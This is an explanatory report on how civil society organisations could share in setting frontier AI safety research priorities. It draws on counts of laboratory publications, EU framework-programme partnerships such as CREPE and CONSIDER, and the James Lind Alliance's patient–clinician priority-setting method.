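# Involving civil society organisations in setting frontier AI safety research priorities

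## Who sets research priorities in frontier AI safety, and what sharing the choice would mean

Frontier AI safety research is the study of how to keep the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time from causing serious harm. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, sorts the risks into malicious use (such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), malfunctions (such as unreliable output or a system that slips out of its operators' control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs).

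Most frontier AI safety research is technical. Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a model. Alignment training adjusts a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. Red-teamers attack a model to find inputs that make it misbehave, and evaluators test whether it can do dangerous things.

A research priority is a question that receives money, staff or computing power ahead of other questions, and four kinds of body control most of those resources. Companies that develop frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, own the models and the computers. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run their own tests and fund work elsewhere. Philanthropic funders, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), support much of the nonprofit research. Academics can in principle choose their own questions, but they have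 far fewer resources. In an older comparison given in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US federal government allocated 1.5 billion dollars to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. Industry can also influence academics' choices indirectly, by affecting which questions lead to grants and tenure, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025).

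Few people set research priorities in frontier AI safety. Olson (2026), in the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guesses that the people who work on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. When people in the field rank topics publicly, they mostly ask one another. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics, and 53 did. For each topic, respondents rated how far they agreed that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage), and that 10 million dollars over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the topics. The top-ranked topic, how new abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from only three raters.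 O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional, which seems right.

### What the laboratories study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to count what companies publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and used another model to sort these into eight categories by title and abstract. Since AI papers can have dozens of authors, they credited each institution only for its share of the author list.

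By that count, the companies' safety work concentrates on alignment and testing, and most of it deals with models before release. Universities now do most of the work on ethics and bias. Company papers average 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for work on areas where deployed systems could do serious damage, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. They found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' output, and 217 university papers, or 6%. They describe this as severe neglect by the companies, but the gap between 4% and 6% is not large, and by that standard the universities neglect these areas too. The breakdown in this table is more interesting. Its shares are their counts divided by each group's total output (1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, after the adjustment for authorship).

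| Area | Company papers | Share of output | University papers | Share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictiveness | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

Companies devote a smaller share of their papers than universities do to medicine and misinformation, and about twice the share to accuracy. This fits a commercial explanation, since inaccuracy is the failing paying customers notice first, but the numbers are small and the keywords crude. For example, the medical search relied on words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients.

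An earlier count illustrates the commercial explanation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training and 24% were about interpretability. They found none on risks from interactions between AI systems. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more useful, so a company has two reasons to fund it. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to keep receiving little research because companies lacked such incentives: interactions between systems, safety by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise faulty to study the fault. The last forecast now looks wrong, as Anthropic's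 alignment website has since carried an open-source replication of a model organism.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with new models against 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each for detail, from 0 to 3, on seven social impacts that range from bias to the working conditions of the people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the comparison itself, since outside studies of bias exist because someone chose to study it, while a release report that skips the subject scores zero. This does not as easily explain the declines in developers' own reporting. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its latest, and reporting on environmental costs fell sharply across the industry after the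 third quarter of 2023. Bias scores did recover in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, but that recovery is based on 11 models. One of the ten developers' representatives interviewed for the study said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers the whole research field, including laboratories, using 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% over that period. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% concern interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Only 11% mention harm to people in at least one sentence of the abstract, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers, partly because the sorting rule classifies most work on social bias as ethics. The rule does not explain why only 28 safety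 papers dealt with scheming by models, the control of untrusted models, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. The catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are therefore nearly as rare in its conference papers as discrimination.

Published work may be a poor guide to the research a company does. Finke, in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, had a language model classify the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found a falling share of safety work at Anthropic. One reader replied that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment website. Another pointed out that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so outsiders can't know what fraction of the total is safety. Delaney and colleagues list reasons why companies also keep safety results private, including competition and the risk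 of showing attackers how a defence works. Publication counts can therefore show what companies choose to publish, but they are much weaker evidence of how companies spend their money.

### Who counts as civil society

A civil society organisation is a body outside government and business that pursues a public or group interest, such as a rights group, union, patient group, faith body or research nonprofit. The term covers both technical safety nonprofits and representative organisations, which have little in common in practice. A technical safety nonprofit mainly does AI safety research or evaluation. Examples include Redwood Research and METR, which measures what frontier models can do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists both as safety organisations, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute. A representative organisation, such as a nurses' union, speaks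 for a membership or an affected group. Many civil society organisations are neither. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, is a think tank that studies the effects of AI on people but does not have those people as members.

The label "civil society" can cover a wide range of organisations. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists some thirty "civil society" bodies among its reviewers. They include the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND, the Royal Society, the Mozilla Foundation and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, but no trade union or patient group. With a label this broad, a laboratory that lets METR test a model can truthfully claim to have involved civil society even if nobody has consulted workers.

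### Where outsiders can enter, and with how much power

Research passes through five stages at which an outside organisation could take part:

1. Naming topics, which settles what is on the list at all.
2. Ranking them, which settles what gets money, staff and computing power first.
3. Designing a study, including what to measure and what result would count as harm.
4. Carrying it out.
5. Publishing the result and using it.

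Decisions made at the early stages limit what participants can change later. O'Brien and colleagues restricted their 105 topics to technical ones, leaving out governance and "sociotechnical" questions, which concern how AI systems and social institutions affect one another. This was reasonable, because they wanted to compare topics of the same kind. But a union that joined at the ranking stage could not have raised the priority of workplace surveillance, because it was not on the list. *Expert Survey* let respondents write in missing topics but did not include them in the ranking.

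An outside organisation can have a weak or strong role at any stage. When it is consulted, it gives its views, but no one has a duty to act on them. As an adviser, it has a standing place and can expect a response to its advice, but someone else makes the decision. When the decision is shared, it has a vote or a veto on what researchers study. It leads when it sets the question itself and others help.

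Strauss and colleagues found no paper in their sample on emotional dependence on chatbots. Suppose a laboratory plans to study it, and a charity that runs a helpline for teenagers wants to take part. The laboratory consults the charity if it sends a draft list of questions, reads the reply and then decides alone. The charity advises if it sits on a panel that sees each design before work begins, and the laboratory has to respond to its objections. The charity shares the decision if the study cannot start without its vote. It leads if it holds the grant, writes the research question and asks the laboratory for usage data.

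The distinction between hearing people and giving them power goes back to Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 described citizen participation in planning as a ladder of eight rungs. At the bottom are manipulation and "therapy", which give people no influence. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein classed all three as tokenism. Partnership is near the top, and citizen control is at the top. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the ladder to AI and reports that developers usually leave users on the informing or consultation rungs at best. The ladder is too harsh on the middle rungs, since advice that changes a study is worth having even if the adviser had no vote. Still, Arnstein was right to rank participation by what outsiders could stop or start.

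By that test, most participation in AI is limited. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 projects that described themselves as participatory. In 3 of them, community stakeholders took part from beginning to end. Every project let people shape the interface, few involved them in designing the model, and none let them conclude that AI was the wrong tool. These projects designed AI products, so they provide little direct evidence about safety research, but the pattern of people joining late and having little influence may still be relevant. Cooperative research, in which outside organisations help to choose the questions and do part of the work, requires much more participation, and it has a longer history in European research policy than in AI.

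An organisation can have a strong role at one stage of research and none at another. For example, a technical nonprofit may lead the testing of a model but have had no say in which dangers the tests cover.

### Reasons for and against

People who want outside involvement give three standard reasons, and these support different guests.

One reason to share the choice is that people who live with a system know about failures that benchmarks do not measure. Silva points to papers which found that toxicity filters, detoxification and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. No test could reveal this harm until somebody thought to consider dialect. Safety research seldom gathers evidence from the people affected. In Silva's count, about 1% of safety papers draw on data from participants, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. Reuel and colleagues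 add that evaluations made without affected communities risk measuring the researchers' assumptions.

Another argument for sharing the choice is legitimacy. People have more reason to accept a decision when those it affects had a part in it. Setting research priorities involves judgements that expertise cannot settle. *Expert Survey* sets its threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars. This is reasonable, and O'Brien and colleagues compare it to practice in nuclear regulation, but the harm from a system that wrongly denies benefits to a million people may not meet it. Whoever picks the threshold therefore decides part of the ranking. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that consultation cannot fix this as long as the same parties control the agenda, the data and the criteria for judging results.

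The last reason rests on the view that people who bear a risk have a right to influence research on it, whether or not their influence improves the findings.

If the aim is knowledge, a technical nonprofit with good engineers may serve better than a union, at least for questions about model behaviour. If the aim is to honour a right, the nonprofit is unsuitable however skilled its engineers, because it does not speak for the people who hold that right. If the aim is legitimacy, the choice depends on whether the people affected would recognise the organisation as theirs. Much of the disagreement about whether laboratories "already work with civil society" seems to arise because people have different reasons for involving it and so count different organisations.

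One practical objection is that outsiders may lack the expertise. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) calls the informedness of participants a perennial challenge. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a related complaint from engineers, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes in how one trains a model. Few people can translate between the two fields. In the 6,442 papers the study examined, 83% of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. The objection is strong when the choice is between two interpretability methods, but much weaker when the choice is about which harms deserve study, because an engineer's training gives no special authority on that question.

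Delay is a serious worry because the field moves so fast. *Expert Survey* took about seven months from the first expert consultations to publication, and it involved only specialists who already knew the vocabulary. A process that first had to explain the topics to its participants would probably take longer, and some of the topics might be out of date by the end. A standing group could shorten the process, but it would draw on the same people each time.

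It can also be unclear whom a civil society organisation represents. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) lists doubtful representativeness among the usual problems with participation, along with tokenism, unequal power and the burden on those who take part. A small patient group that sends its only policy officer to a laboratory's workshop has less time for other work, so the groups that attend will tend to be those with funding and staff. This is a fair criticism of civil society involvement, but it applies at least as much to the present arrangement, in which 53 specialists can produce the field's first comprehensive ranking.

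Outsiders may also leak details of an unreleased model or an unpatched weakness, and the risk grows as more people have access. The risk is lower when outsiders help name and rank topics, which rarely requires secrets, than when they help design and run tests of dangerous abilities, which often does.

Four constraints limit how far the choice of research priorities in frontier AI can be shared. Companies keep usage logs, incident reports and internal test results confidential, so outsiders often cannot see which questions need asking. Laboratories and governments also have security grounds for withholding details that would help an attacker defeat a safeguard or steal a model. Companies have a commercial incentive to publish research that makes their products look good and hold back the rest, a practice for which *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) finds a precedent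 in the tobacco industry. Finally, the rules of publicly funded research, such as those on eligibility and conflicts of interest, limit how far a government body can let an outside organisation decide where public money goes, particularly if that organisation hopes to receive some of it.

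## Civil society organisations in European Union research projects

The European Union was experimenting with civil society involvement in publicly funded research long before any government had an AI safety institute. It funds research through multi-year framework programmes, including the Sixth (FP6, 2002 to 2006) and the Seventh (FP7, 2007 to 2013). The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes calls for proposals on particular topics, and consortia of universities, companies and other bodies compete for the grants. One partner in each consortium, the coordinator, answers to the Commission for the whole project. A civil society organisation could in principle help the Commission choose topics or join a consortium after the topics were chosen, but nearly all the evidence is about organisations joining consortia.

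### From a seminar to a funding call

In November 2005 the Commission's research department held a seminar, Gover'Science, to review FP6 projects on science and governance and draw lessons for FP7. In *From science and society to science in society* (2006), the seminar's rapporteur, Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex, turned the discussion into a proposal for "co-operative research".

A Rwandan newspaper, The New Times, later printed what appears to be the opening of Stirling's report. According to its *Background-from projects to prospects*, the 37 participants came from 27 projects, and most were academics. *The ‘Gover’Science’ Process*, also in The New Times, describes how they set much of their own agenda by suggesting more than 50 topics and voting on them, ending up with five discussion groups. But the call to open research to outsiders came mainly from researchers, not from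 the organisations that would have to find the staff and time for it.

Stirling defined cooperative research as close joint work by researchers and non-researchers. *Cooperative research processes in CREPE* (Oreszczyn, Levidow and Hinchliffe, 2011) quotes his main proposals. Outsiders should join "upstream", at the earliest stages of research. The partners should examine the purpose of a line of research, the alternatives to it and its possible effects on society and the environment. They should combine formal and informal knowledge, and value the tensions that result. Stirling argued that values, sectional interests and political and economic power already shape knowledge and that research should acknowledge this, without claiming that lay people make better experts than the experts.

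That argument is stronger for choosing questions than for interpreting results. A farmer's interest in cheap water is a good reason to ask different questions about irrigation, but it does not change how much water a crop needs.

The seminar's attendees used "participation" only for the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. The New Times reports that this ruled out conventional consultation and exercises to manage an organisation's reputation. But the attendees struggled to define exactly how participation differs from consultation, which probably made it harder for officials to write the calls.

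A second group of advisers to the Commission, which included Stirling, soon reached a similar view in *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously* (Felt, Wynne and colleagues, 2007). They argued that officials let the public discuss a technology's risks after experts have established the facts, but don't let it discuss the purposes and priorities behind the research. They wanted structured ways to appraise the benefits that an innovation's promoters promise. In terms of the five stages of research, they wanted outsiders to help name and rank topics, and thought outsiders were usually invited too late to do so.

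Earlier framework programme calls had encouraged consortia to involve civil society organisations, but this often meant consulting them or having them attend meetings about the results, according to the *Final Report Summary* on the CREPE project in CORDIS, the Commission's research database. The last FP6 call invited civil society organisations to lead projects that would build their capacity for research, and FP7's first call explicitly asked for cooperative research. It is unclear how much Stirling influenced these changes. STACS, one of the capacity-building projects, began in March 2006, only four months after the seminar, so the Commission had probably already planned the capacity-building work by then.

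The European Commission's *GoverScience Civil Society Organisations Seminar* (2009) describes three kinds of grant that FP7 offered, in its proceedings of a follow-up meeting in October 2008. Capacity-building grants paid civil society organisations to assess existing research, identify topics and look for partners. Cooperative research grants paid for joint work between researchers and non-researchers, who could include officials and businesses. A scheme "for the benefit of specific groups" paid for research by partnerships of civil society and research organisations. The civil society partners either owned a share of the results or had full rights to use and spread them.

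None of these grants gave civil society organisations a vote on the calls. The closest equivalent was the "social platform", where civil society organisations and researchers jointly drew up future research agendas for the Commission's social science programme. In late 2008 the only one was on cities, and a second, on families, was about to start. Industry had a much broader channel in the European Technology Platforms, through which it expressed its research priorities across many fields. These were in theory open to everyone with a stake, but according to the European Commission very few had significant civil society participation.

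### How many projects had a civil society partner

The main evidence on how these partnerships worked comes from CONSIDER, an EU-funded study that ran from 2012 to 2015 under Bernd Carsten Stahl of De Montfort University. Its final report, *Civil Society Organisations in Designing Research Governance* (2015), states that about one in four FP7 projects had at least one civil society partner, but elsewhere gives the figure as 21%.

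Both figures come from a 2012 survey of FP7 project coordinators, which received 2,959 completed replies. *Are Civil Society Organisations Doing Research?* (Legris Revel, 2014) reports that the questionnaire went to 14,000 coordinators, which gives a reply rate of 21%. The final report puts the number at 17,032, which gives 17%. The 21% reply rate matches the lower estimate of participation only by coincidence.

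With nearly 3,000 replies, random error is less than two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is that the coordinators who replied may not be typical. Those with a civil society partner had more reason to fill in a questionnaire about such partners than those who had never thought about the matter, and CONSIDER found that some researchers had not considered such participation. If one in four of those who replied had a partner, and those who did not reply were half as likely to have one, the share across all projects would be about 15%. If none of those who did not reply had a partner, it would be about 5%. The final report does not compare the two groups, so the survey supports the figure of one in four only for those who replied. That figure is likely to be too high for FP7 as a whole.

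It is also unclear which organisations the coordinators counted as civil society. The Commission's definition excluded organisations that represent commercial interests. CONSIDER's researchers debated whether to include profit-making bodies, and they list industry, agriculture and fishing, alongside patients, among the interests that partners typically represented. The survey could therefore have counted a fishing association that the Commission's definition would exclude as a trade lobby. The same difficulty arose with the trade association among the "civil society" reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*.

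The survey could not show how much influence a partner had, so the researchers followed it with two more questionnaires and 33 case studies, 20 of which covered EU-funded projects. They held 107 interviews with coordinators, civil society representatives, academics and funders. They chose the FP7 cases to vary in how closely the partners worked together and in whether a scientist or a civil society organisation led. The cases can therefore show what kinds of partnership exist, but not how common each kind is.

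### Six kinds of partnership

CONSIDER sorted the cases along two dimensions. One is how closely the organisation works with the other partners. A distant organisation might sit on an advisory board, work as a subcontractor or even be studied in the research. In a balanced project, the organisation is a full partner and normally takes part in the main decisions. In a driven project, it leads, prepares the decisions and has a strong veto.

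The other dimension is what the organisation contributes to knowledge. In a focused role, it has a well-defined task, such as publicising the results or relating them to practical experience, and no access to the core of the research. In a transformative role, it becomes a co-researcher and may help define the problem, find blind spots and develop the methods. Combining the two dimensions gives six types, each with its own difficulty for whoever runs the project.

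| Working relationship | Focused role | Transformative role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distant | Peripheral-marginal: keeping the organisation involved when partners think it matters little | Peripheral-dominant: including a motivated and influential organisation while limiting its hold on the scientific agenda |
| Balanced | Cooperative-restrictive: including the organisation in a few limited areas | Cooperative-inclusive: bridging the different working habits of the professions involved |
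| Driven | Community-related: letting the organisation drive progress while limiting the roles it can take | Community-based: organising joint work under conditions set outside academia |

The researchers published no individual cases because they had promised their interviewees anonymity, but other EU projects can illustrate the extremes. The older practice that CORDIS describes, in which an organisation attended a meeting to hear about the results, belongs in the peripheral-marginal corner.

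CREPE comes close to the community-based corner. This project on farming and the environment won its grant under FP7's first call for cooperative research. The Open University coordinated it, so as a whole it was a balanced project, but civil society organisations led most of the individual studies. FRCIVAM, an agricultural extension agency, studied short food chains, in which farmers sell to local consumers with few or no intermediaries, and the Transnational Institute studied biofuels. Another partner studied water scarcity in Spain and brought the opposing sides of local water conflicts into its workshops. It questioned the EU policy assumption that more efficient irrigation saves water. CORDIS reports that in south-eastern Spain, efficient irrigation had made expanding cultivation more profitable and so increased water use.

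Oreszczyn and colleagues, who took part in CREPE and studied how it worked, found that funding every partner made the partnership more equal, because the civil society organisations could pay for staff time or new posts. Academics helped with research methods. The partners also changed one another's plans. The team studying community-supported agriculture in Italy had meant to examine a single initiative, but realised after a workshop that this was too narrow and too ambitious. All the partners called the experience positive, though this deserves slightly less weight because they were assessing their own project.

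CREPE also shows a risk of letting an organisation lead a study. The Transnational Institute called biofuels "agrofuels", a pejorative term, and worked mainly with groups that shared its critical view. Its study may still be right, but a reader who disagrees has less reason to trust it than the Spanish water study, in which people with opposing interests took part.

The grid is useful mainly because it separates leading a project from shaping its research. An organisation can run a project but leave the research to others, or have a minor role and still change the research questions. If a laboratory gave a helpline charity equal standing in a study of emotional dependence but asked it only to present the findings to teenagers, the partnership would be cooperative-restrictive. Oreszczyn and colleagues doubt that any such typology can fully capture partnerships, because roles in CREPE were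 too varied to rank on a scale of involvement. The grid is also limited as a guide to choosing research priorities because it describes projects that already have funding, and even a community-based project may be answering a question that somebody else set in the funding call.

### Why partnerships failed

According to CONSIDER, the most important barriers were bureaucracy and a lack of money, time and staff. These barriers hit small organisations hardest, because such organisations rarely employ anyone just to do administration. CREPE had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Staff left its civil society partners more often than its universities, and took expertise with them. Delays in funding or contract negotiations also caused problems, and most of the studies needed some redesign after they had begun.

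These barriers favoured professional organisations. Legris Revel reports that FP7 projects privileged them over grassroots activists. According to CONSIDER's final report, organisations need paid, experienced staff to cope with EU research, but professionalisation tends to weaken their links with the people whose views were a reason to involve them, including opponents of public policy. Civil society representatives in these projects are usually well educated, and some have research experience. They can contribute knowledge of an affected group, but they are not ordinary members of the public.

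Other common complaints were that civil society organisations ranked low in the consortium's hierarchy, that nobody had divided the tasks clearly, or that partners never settled their different ideas of what the project was for. Partners also disagreed about methods, but so did academics from different disciplines. CONSIDER also lists clashes between commercial and scientific interests, but its cases are anonymous, so there is no published example to examine.

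Some academics also feared that a civil society partner would make their research look less scientific. At the 2008 meeting, participants said that many people saw work with such partners as less prestigious than mainstream research, and even as harmful to a career. The European Commission's proceedings report a common view of such work as a sideline that scientists may take up after they retire, and argue that it should count for more in a researcher's career. Some civil society organisations, in turn, suspected that universities wanted them only as a way to get new funding.

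CONSIDER found that the smaller a civil society organisation's role in a project, the more likely a conflict. Projects with conflicts typically had a single civil society partner, which contributed at the end and whose value the other partners did not recognise. Some organisations had joined at the start, but the structure of the project kept them out of its internal decisions.

A likely explanation is that the partners wanted different things. Policymakers often hoped that civil society involvement would build public support for research, scientists hoped it would improve the research, and civil society organisations tended to want both. If the organisation is present when the partners draw up the plan, they can discover this mismatch early enough to make changes. If it joins at the end, it can only approve the work or object to it. If it is the only civil society organisation in the consortium,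 it also has no obvious ally when it objects.

This explanation is partly conjecture, and the 33 cases can't rule out the reverse, that coordinators sidelined organisations because they were already quarrelling with them. If the explanation is right, a laboratory that tries to avoid friction by bringing in a civil society organisation late and giving it a small task may well cause more friction.

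Goodwill was also not enough to keep people involved. CONSIDER recruited about 100 people into a network of associates to inform its own research, but it became fairly inactive despite the researchers' efforts, and they eventually turned it into a newsletter.

### What the funding rules allowed

FP7's calls were open, so civil society organisations could take part without an invitation, which companies seldom allow. They needed only partners and a good enough proposal. But partners were hard to find for organisations with no university contacts, and the special schemes were small. The environment programme, one of the first to use the scheme for specific groups, funded two projects from its first call and three from its second.

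The financial rules also put the same organisations at a disadvantage. FP7 paid 75% of the research costs of non-profit research organisations but only 50% of those of civil society organisations, which therefore had to find twice as much money elsewhere for research that cost the same. Unlike academic partners, they often had no access to national matching funds, and a late payment could leave them seriously short of cash. According to the European Commission's proceedings, the difference in rates deterred research organisations from choosing civil society partners, since other partners brought more money into a project. FP7 could pay the full cost of training and dissemination, which probably gave consortia another reason to leave the publicity to civil society organisations and keep the research for themselves.

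Peer review, in which outside experts score the proposals, gave unknown organisations a chance to win on merit and offered some protection against research that only confirms what a campaign group already believes. But the main application form was designed around the stages of an ordinary academic project, and left little room for the time partners need to understand one another. The 2008 participants wanted reviewers to give credit for building this understanding. CONSIDER later advised policymakers to rethink what counts as scientific excellence, and advised reviewers to consider a project's relevance to the public.

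Partners in an FP7 project normally signed a consortium agreement, a contract with each other covering matters such as voting, money and ownership of results. Such a contract can protect a small organisation, but it can also keep the organisation's standing low throughout the project. In CREPE, all partners shared in the management, though Oreszczyn and colleagues note that the coordinator kept final responsibility for the finished work and for distributing the money.

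FP7 also expected partners to make their results known. This suited most civil society organisations, which wanted findings to use in public debate, but they often needed them sooner than researchers could produce them. Academics, whose careers depended on publications, also had reason to wait for a journal. A duty to publish would be harder to apply to research on defeating an AI model's safeguards, because publishing it could do harm.

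The 2008 participants wanted the Commission to set aside part of the research budget for these partnerships, to use two-stage calls so that organisations could test an idea before writing a full proposal, and to offer grants of up to 75,000 euros for preparation. They also wanted contributions in kind, such as staff time, to count towards a partner's share of the costs.

### After FP7

The scheme for specific groups ended with FP7. The next programme, Horizon 2020 (2014–2020), made public engagement part of a wider policy called responsible research and innovation. According to CONSIDER, this policy applied across the programme and had a significant budget line. Horizon 2020 replaced the split funding rates with a single rate, up to the full direct costs, for all partners in a research project, so a university no longer lost money by choosing a charity over another university.

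Horizon Europe (2021–2027) kept public involvement as an aim, particularly in its "missions" on subjects such as cancer and climate adaptation, but it has no separate programme to replace Horizon 2020's Science with and for Society. Civil society organisations now compete mostly as ordinary partners in general calls. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor for 2028 to 2034 and tied much of its collaborative research to a new European Competitiveness Fund. The room this leaves for civil society will depend largely on the work programmes, in which the Commission sets out its calls.

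## How patients and clinicians rank medical research questions together

Most civil society organisations in EU research joined projects whose topics someone else had already chosen. In British health research, patients and clinicians can rank the topics themselves. The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative started in 2004, helps them form priority-setting partnerships. Each partnership covers one condition or area of care and ends with a list of about ten questions its members most want researchers to study. The first partnership, on asthma, finished in 2007. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026) puts the number of partnerships so far at more than 200.

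The James Lind Alliance (2021) argues that drug companies and researchers have traditionally chosen what to study, and have neglected questions that patients and clinicians face every day. It therefore gives votes only to people with experience of the condition, their carers, and the health and social care professionals who look after them. Researchers who do not treat patients can advise but cannot vote. Drug companies can neither vote nor pay for the work, because they may gain from the result and already have other ways to influence research.

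### From an open survey to a top ten

A partnership starts with a steering group of about 12 people, who represent patients, carers and clinicians and often come from charities or professional bodies. The group usually meets monthly, and an adviser from the alliance chairs the meetings as a neutral facilitator. The group decides the scope and publishes a protocol, and its members declare their interests.

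It then runs an open survey, usually for two or three months. The survey asks people to write about what matters to them rather than to submit "research questions", since that request might put off people who know little about research. The number of respondents varies widely. The partnership on life after stroke heard from 106 people, and the one on bipolar disorder heard from 3,285, who sent in 14,398 questions. The alliance sets no minimum and would rather have a wide range of respondents than a large number. A Dutch partnership on childhood arthritis found that few young children had replied, so it held focus groups with 10- to 13-year-olds. The children's two favourite questions reached the final top ten.

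An information specialist sorts the replies, sets aside those outside the scope, merges duplicates and rewrites the rest as questions that a study could answer. In the childhood disability partnership, for example, one parent asked whether ordinary schools were too stressful for many children with autism or attention disorders, and mentioned a 13-year-old daughter who had been through a breakdown. The specialist has to turn that into such a question without losing the parent's point. The alliance admits that this work is subjective, so it requires a record linking every final question to the original replies, and the steering group reviews the wording.

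The specialist also checks the questions against existing research. A question counts as unanswered if no up-to-date, reliable systematic review (a study that gathers and assesses all the research on a question) addresses it, or if such reviews show that the answer is uncertain. Answered questions drop out, but they can still be useful. The dementia partnership passed its answered questions to the communications team at the Alzheimer's Society, since people had evidently not heard the answers.

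A second survey, often open for one or two months, shortens the list. The alliance suggests including no more than 60 to 70 questions. Respondents choose the ten they think most important, and some partnerships also ask them to rank those ten. The alliance advises against asking people to rate every question on a scale, because the scores are too close together to separate the questions. O'Brien and colleagues used ratings of this kind to rank their 105 AI safety topics.

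The last step is a workshop, usually a day long, at which 12 to 30 people discuss about 25 questions. They split into three small groups, each a mix of patients, carers and clinicians. Each person in turn names the questions they find most and least important, and then each group ranks the whole set. The facilitators combine the three rankings, and the participants form new groups and rank again. Finally, everyone meets to agree on the top ten, with a vote if discussion fails. An online version, which the alliance introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic, covers only 15 to 18 questions and leaves out the final round of ranking.

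The alliance accepts that different people on a different day might have produced a different list, so the gap between tenth and eleventh place probably means little. It also requires partnerships to publish the full ranking and the longer list behind it, so funders can look beyond the first ten. In the autism partnership, for example, 1,213 people submitted 3,331 questions. The second survey, which contained 40 questions, drew 1,266 participants, and 25 questions went to the workshop.

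The process typically takes 12 to 18 months. The guidebook gives no standard price, because much depends on what supporters provide for free, but it does estimate staff time. The adviser needs about 10 days, the information specialist 20 to 30, and a coordinator at least one or two days a week throughout. This comes to between 80 and 200 working days, excluding the leader's time, extra facilitators, travel and payments to patients. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, pays for the alliance's central staff but does not normally fund individual partnerships, which have to find their own money. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* notes that this money cannot come from commercial sources.

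### Equal groups or equal votes

Patients and clinicians rarely reply to the second survey in equal numbers, so the larger group could decide the result if a partnership added up all the votes. The alliance therefore has partnerships rank the questions separately for each group, then combine the two rankings with equal weight.

In an invented example, 300 patients and 60 clinicians in an arthritis partnership each rank five questions, giving five points to their first choice, four to their second, and so on down to one. Pooling adds up the points from all 360 people. The alliance's method first ranks the questions within each group. It then gives each group's top question five points, its second four, and so on, and adds only these points together.

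| Invented question | Patients' points | Clinicians' points | Pooled points | Position scores (patients + clinicians) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Does diet affect flare-ups? | 1,260 | 100 | 1,360 (1st) | 5 + 1 = 6 (3rd) |
| B. Which exercises reduce pain? | 1,040 | 210 | 1,250 (2nd) | 4 + 4 = 8 (1st) |
| C. What helps people stay in work? | 900 | 150 | 1,050 (3rd) | 3 + 2 = 5 (4th) |
| D. When is it safe to stop a drug? | 750 | 250 | 1,000 (4th) | 2 + 5 = 7 (2nd) |
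| E. Which scan predicts decline? | 550 | 190 | 740 (5th) | 1 + 3 = 4 (5th) |

The pooled order is the same as the patients' order, so the clinicians' votes did not change it. If the two groups have equal weight, the question about exercise comes first because both groups rank it second. The question about stopping a drug rises from fourth to second, and the question about diet falls from first to third.

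Equal weight has drawbacks too. Each clinician now counts for as much as five patients, which makes sense if the aim is to balance two kinds of experience, but not if it is to give each person an equal say. The result also depends on how the steering group divides people up. If carers had a separate ranking, the clinicians' share of the weight would fall from a half to a third. Position scores don't reflect how strongly a group prefers its top question, since a question that comes first by one point gets the same score as one that comes first by 500.

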